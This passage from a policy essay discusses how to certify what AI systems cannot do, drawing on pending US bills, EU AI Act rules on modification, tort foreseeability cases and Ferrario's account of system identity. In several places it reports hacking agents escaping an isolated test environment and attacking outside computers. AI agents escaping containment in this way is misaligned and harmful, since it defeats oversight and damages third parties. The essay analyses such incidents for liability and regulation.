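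Three bills in Congress would go further, though none had become law as of December, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended behavior harms third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

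The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all the conditions in the argument, because its evaluators would have an insider's access without depending on the company's goodwill. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, the length will grow about fourteenfold in 18 months. Approval under the MONITOR Act could come before a model causes any harm, but an official who has to approve or reject a model might approve it without knowing its limits.

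### Deployers and users

A hospital that has used a tumor classifier for two years knows things about it that the developer doesn't, such as how often it misses tumors on scans from an old machine. EU law uses this knowledge by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, partly with information from the organizations that deploy them.

An organization that has bought a system, such as a hospital with a tumor classifier, can certify a narrow claim, for instance that the classifier missed no more than 15 percent of tumors on the hospital's new machines last year. The hospital's patients need this assurance, and it already answers to them. But it can't certify what the same network would do elsewhere, or whether next month's version will behave the same way. It may also be reluctant to find fault with an expensive product it has just bought.

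Trade secrets make it harder to certify what a system cannot do. Busuioc discusses a proprietary program that many American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and which the news organization ProPublica found to be biased against Black defendants. A judge who can't see how such a program reaches its scores can't explain a decision that relied on it. Busuioc recommends that public bodies choose interpretable models over opaque ones, whether the opacity comes from secrecy or from how neural networks work. This is good advice for scoring defendants, but no interpretable substitute exists for a general-purpose language model.

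She also observes that a public official usually makes the final decision, using a program's output as one input. A certificate for the program alone would miss errors caused by the official trusting the program too much. The deployer is best placed to look for these errors because the official works for it. Defendants and patients most need a reliable certificate, but they have no choice about the program and no access to it.

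### What a developer should have known

A certifier is responsible for what it has stated, but a developer may also be held responsible for dangers it never mentioned and didn't know about. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

To decide whether harm was foreseeable, a court considers what a reasonably careful company would have expected, whatever the staff actually expected. Usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, where it exploded, and he suffered severe burns. Hardly anyone would have predicted an explosion, but the House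 of Lords held that the boy could recover damages, because a lamp can obviously burn a child.

By the same reasoning, California might only need to show that a company running thousands of hacking agents with reduced safeguards should have expected some to escape and attack a stranger's computers. It wouldn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted hundreds of agents forming teams. OpenAI could reply that it had tested the isolated environment and had good reason to trust it, but the strength of that reason depends on how hard anyone had tried to break out.

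In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas*, a 1991 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers must warn of risks that were "known or knowable" in light of the best scientific knowledge available at the time. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty to warn by not testing its products.

This rule has a drawback for system cards. If a developer writes that its model might escape from a test environment, and the model later does, the sentence is evidence that the developer foresaw the escape. Lawyers may then advise the company to write less. A legislature could address this by requiring the disclosure, so that omitting it also carries a risk.

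### After an update

A ladder's certificate stays accurate until the ladder wears out or someone modifies it, but developers modify AI systems often. Ferrario's paper is about when an updated system still counts as the same one, which determines whether an earlier assessment still applies.

Under the EU AI Act, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance don't count, so a developer whose original assessment covered monthly retraining of a classifier doesn't need a new certificate each month.

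Ferrario imagines a system that a provider has sold to twelve hospitals to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. When a respiratory disease outbreak changes who comes to one hospital, the provider retrains the system every night for a month. It adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, along with a feature that explains each decision by describing what would have changed it. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't directly oversee. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that it's the same system. Many clinicians disagree because the explanations have become useless, and they want a full reassessment.

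According to Ferrario, a system stays the same only if it keeps the same technical function, has the same commitments about how it should work (its "trustworthiness profile") and meets them to the same overall degree (its "trustworthiness level"). The fairness constraints and the explanations change the triage system's commitments, so it counts as a different system unless the provider had planned the changes. This explains the clinicians' complaint better than accuracy does.

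But the proposal has two weaknesses as a test for certificates of limits. First, the trustworthiness level combines many measurements into one number, so a gain in speed could hide a loss in security. Second, all three conditions concern what the system is supposed to do. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that finished the Cooling Tower range presumably had the same function and commitments as the older one, but a statement that the model couldn't finish that range would have become false.

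The same difficulty arises between two copies of a system. Ferrario describes two airports that buy face-recognition systems from one vendor. The systems use the same underlying models and pass identical tests, but one is faster and costs far more. Officials can reasonably treat them as the same for checking passengers in a queue. But speed might be decisive for a limit on what someone could do with the system, because a system that searches ten times as fast can track ten times as many people for the same money.

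A certificate that a system cannot do something has to name the version of the weights, the tools and the computing budget. The certifier should withdraw it if any of these changes in a way that could help the model succeed. The certificate also needs an expiry date, because users can find new methods even when the system has not changed, as AI Dungeon players did when they got GPT-3 to multiply.
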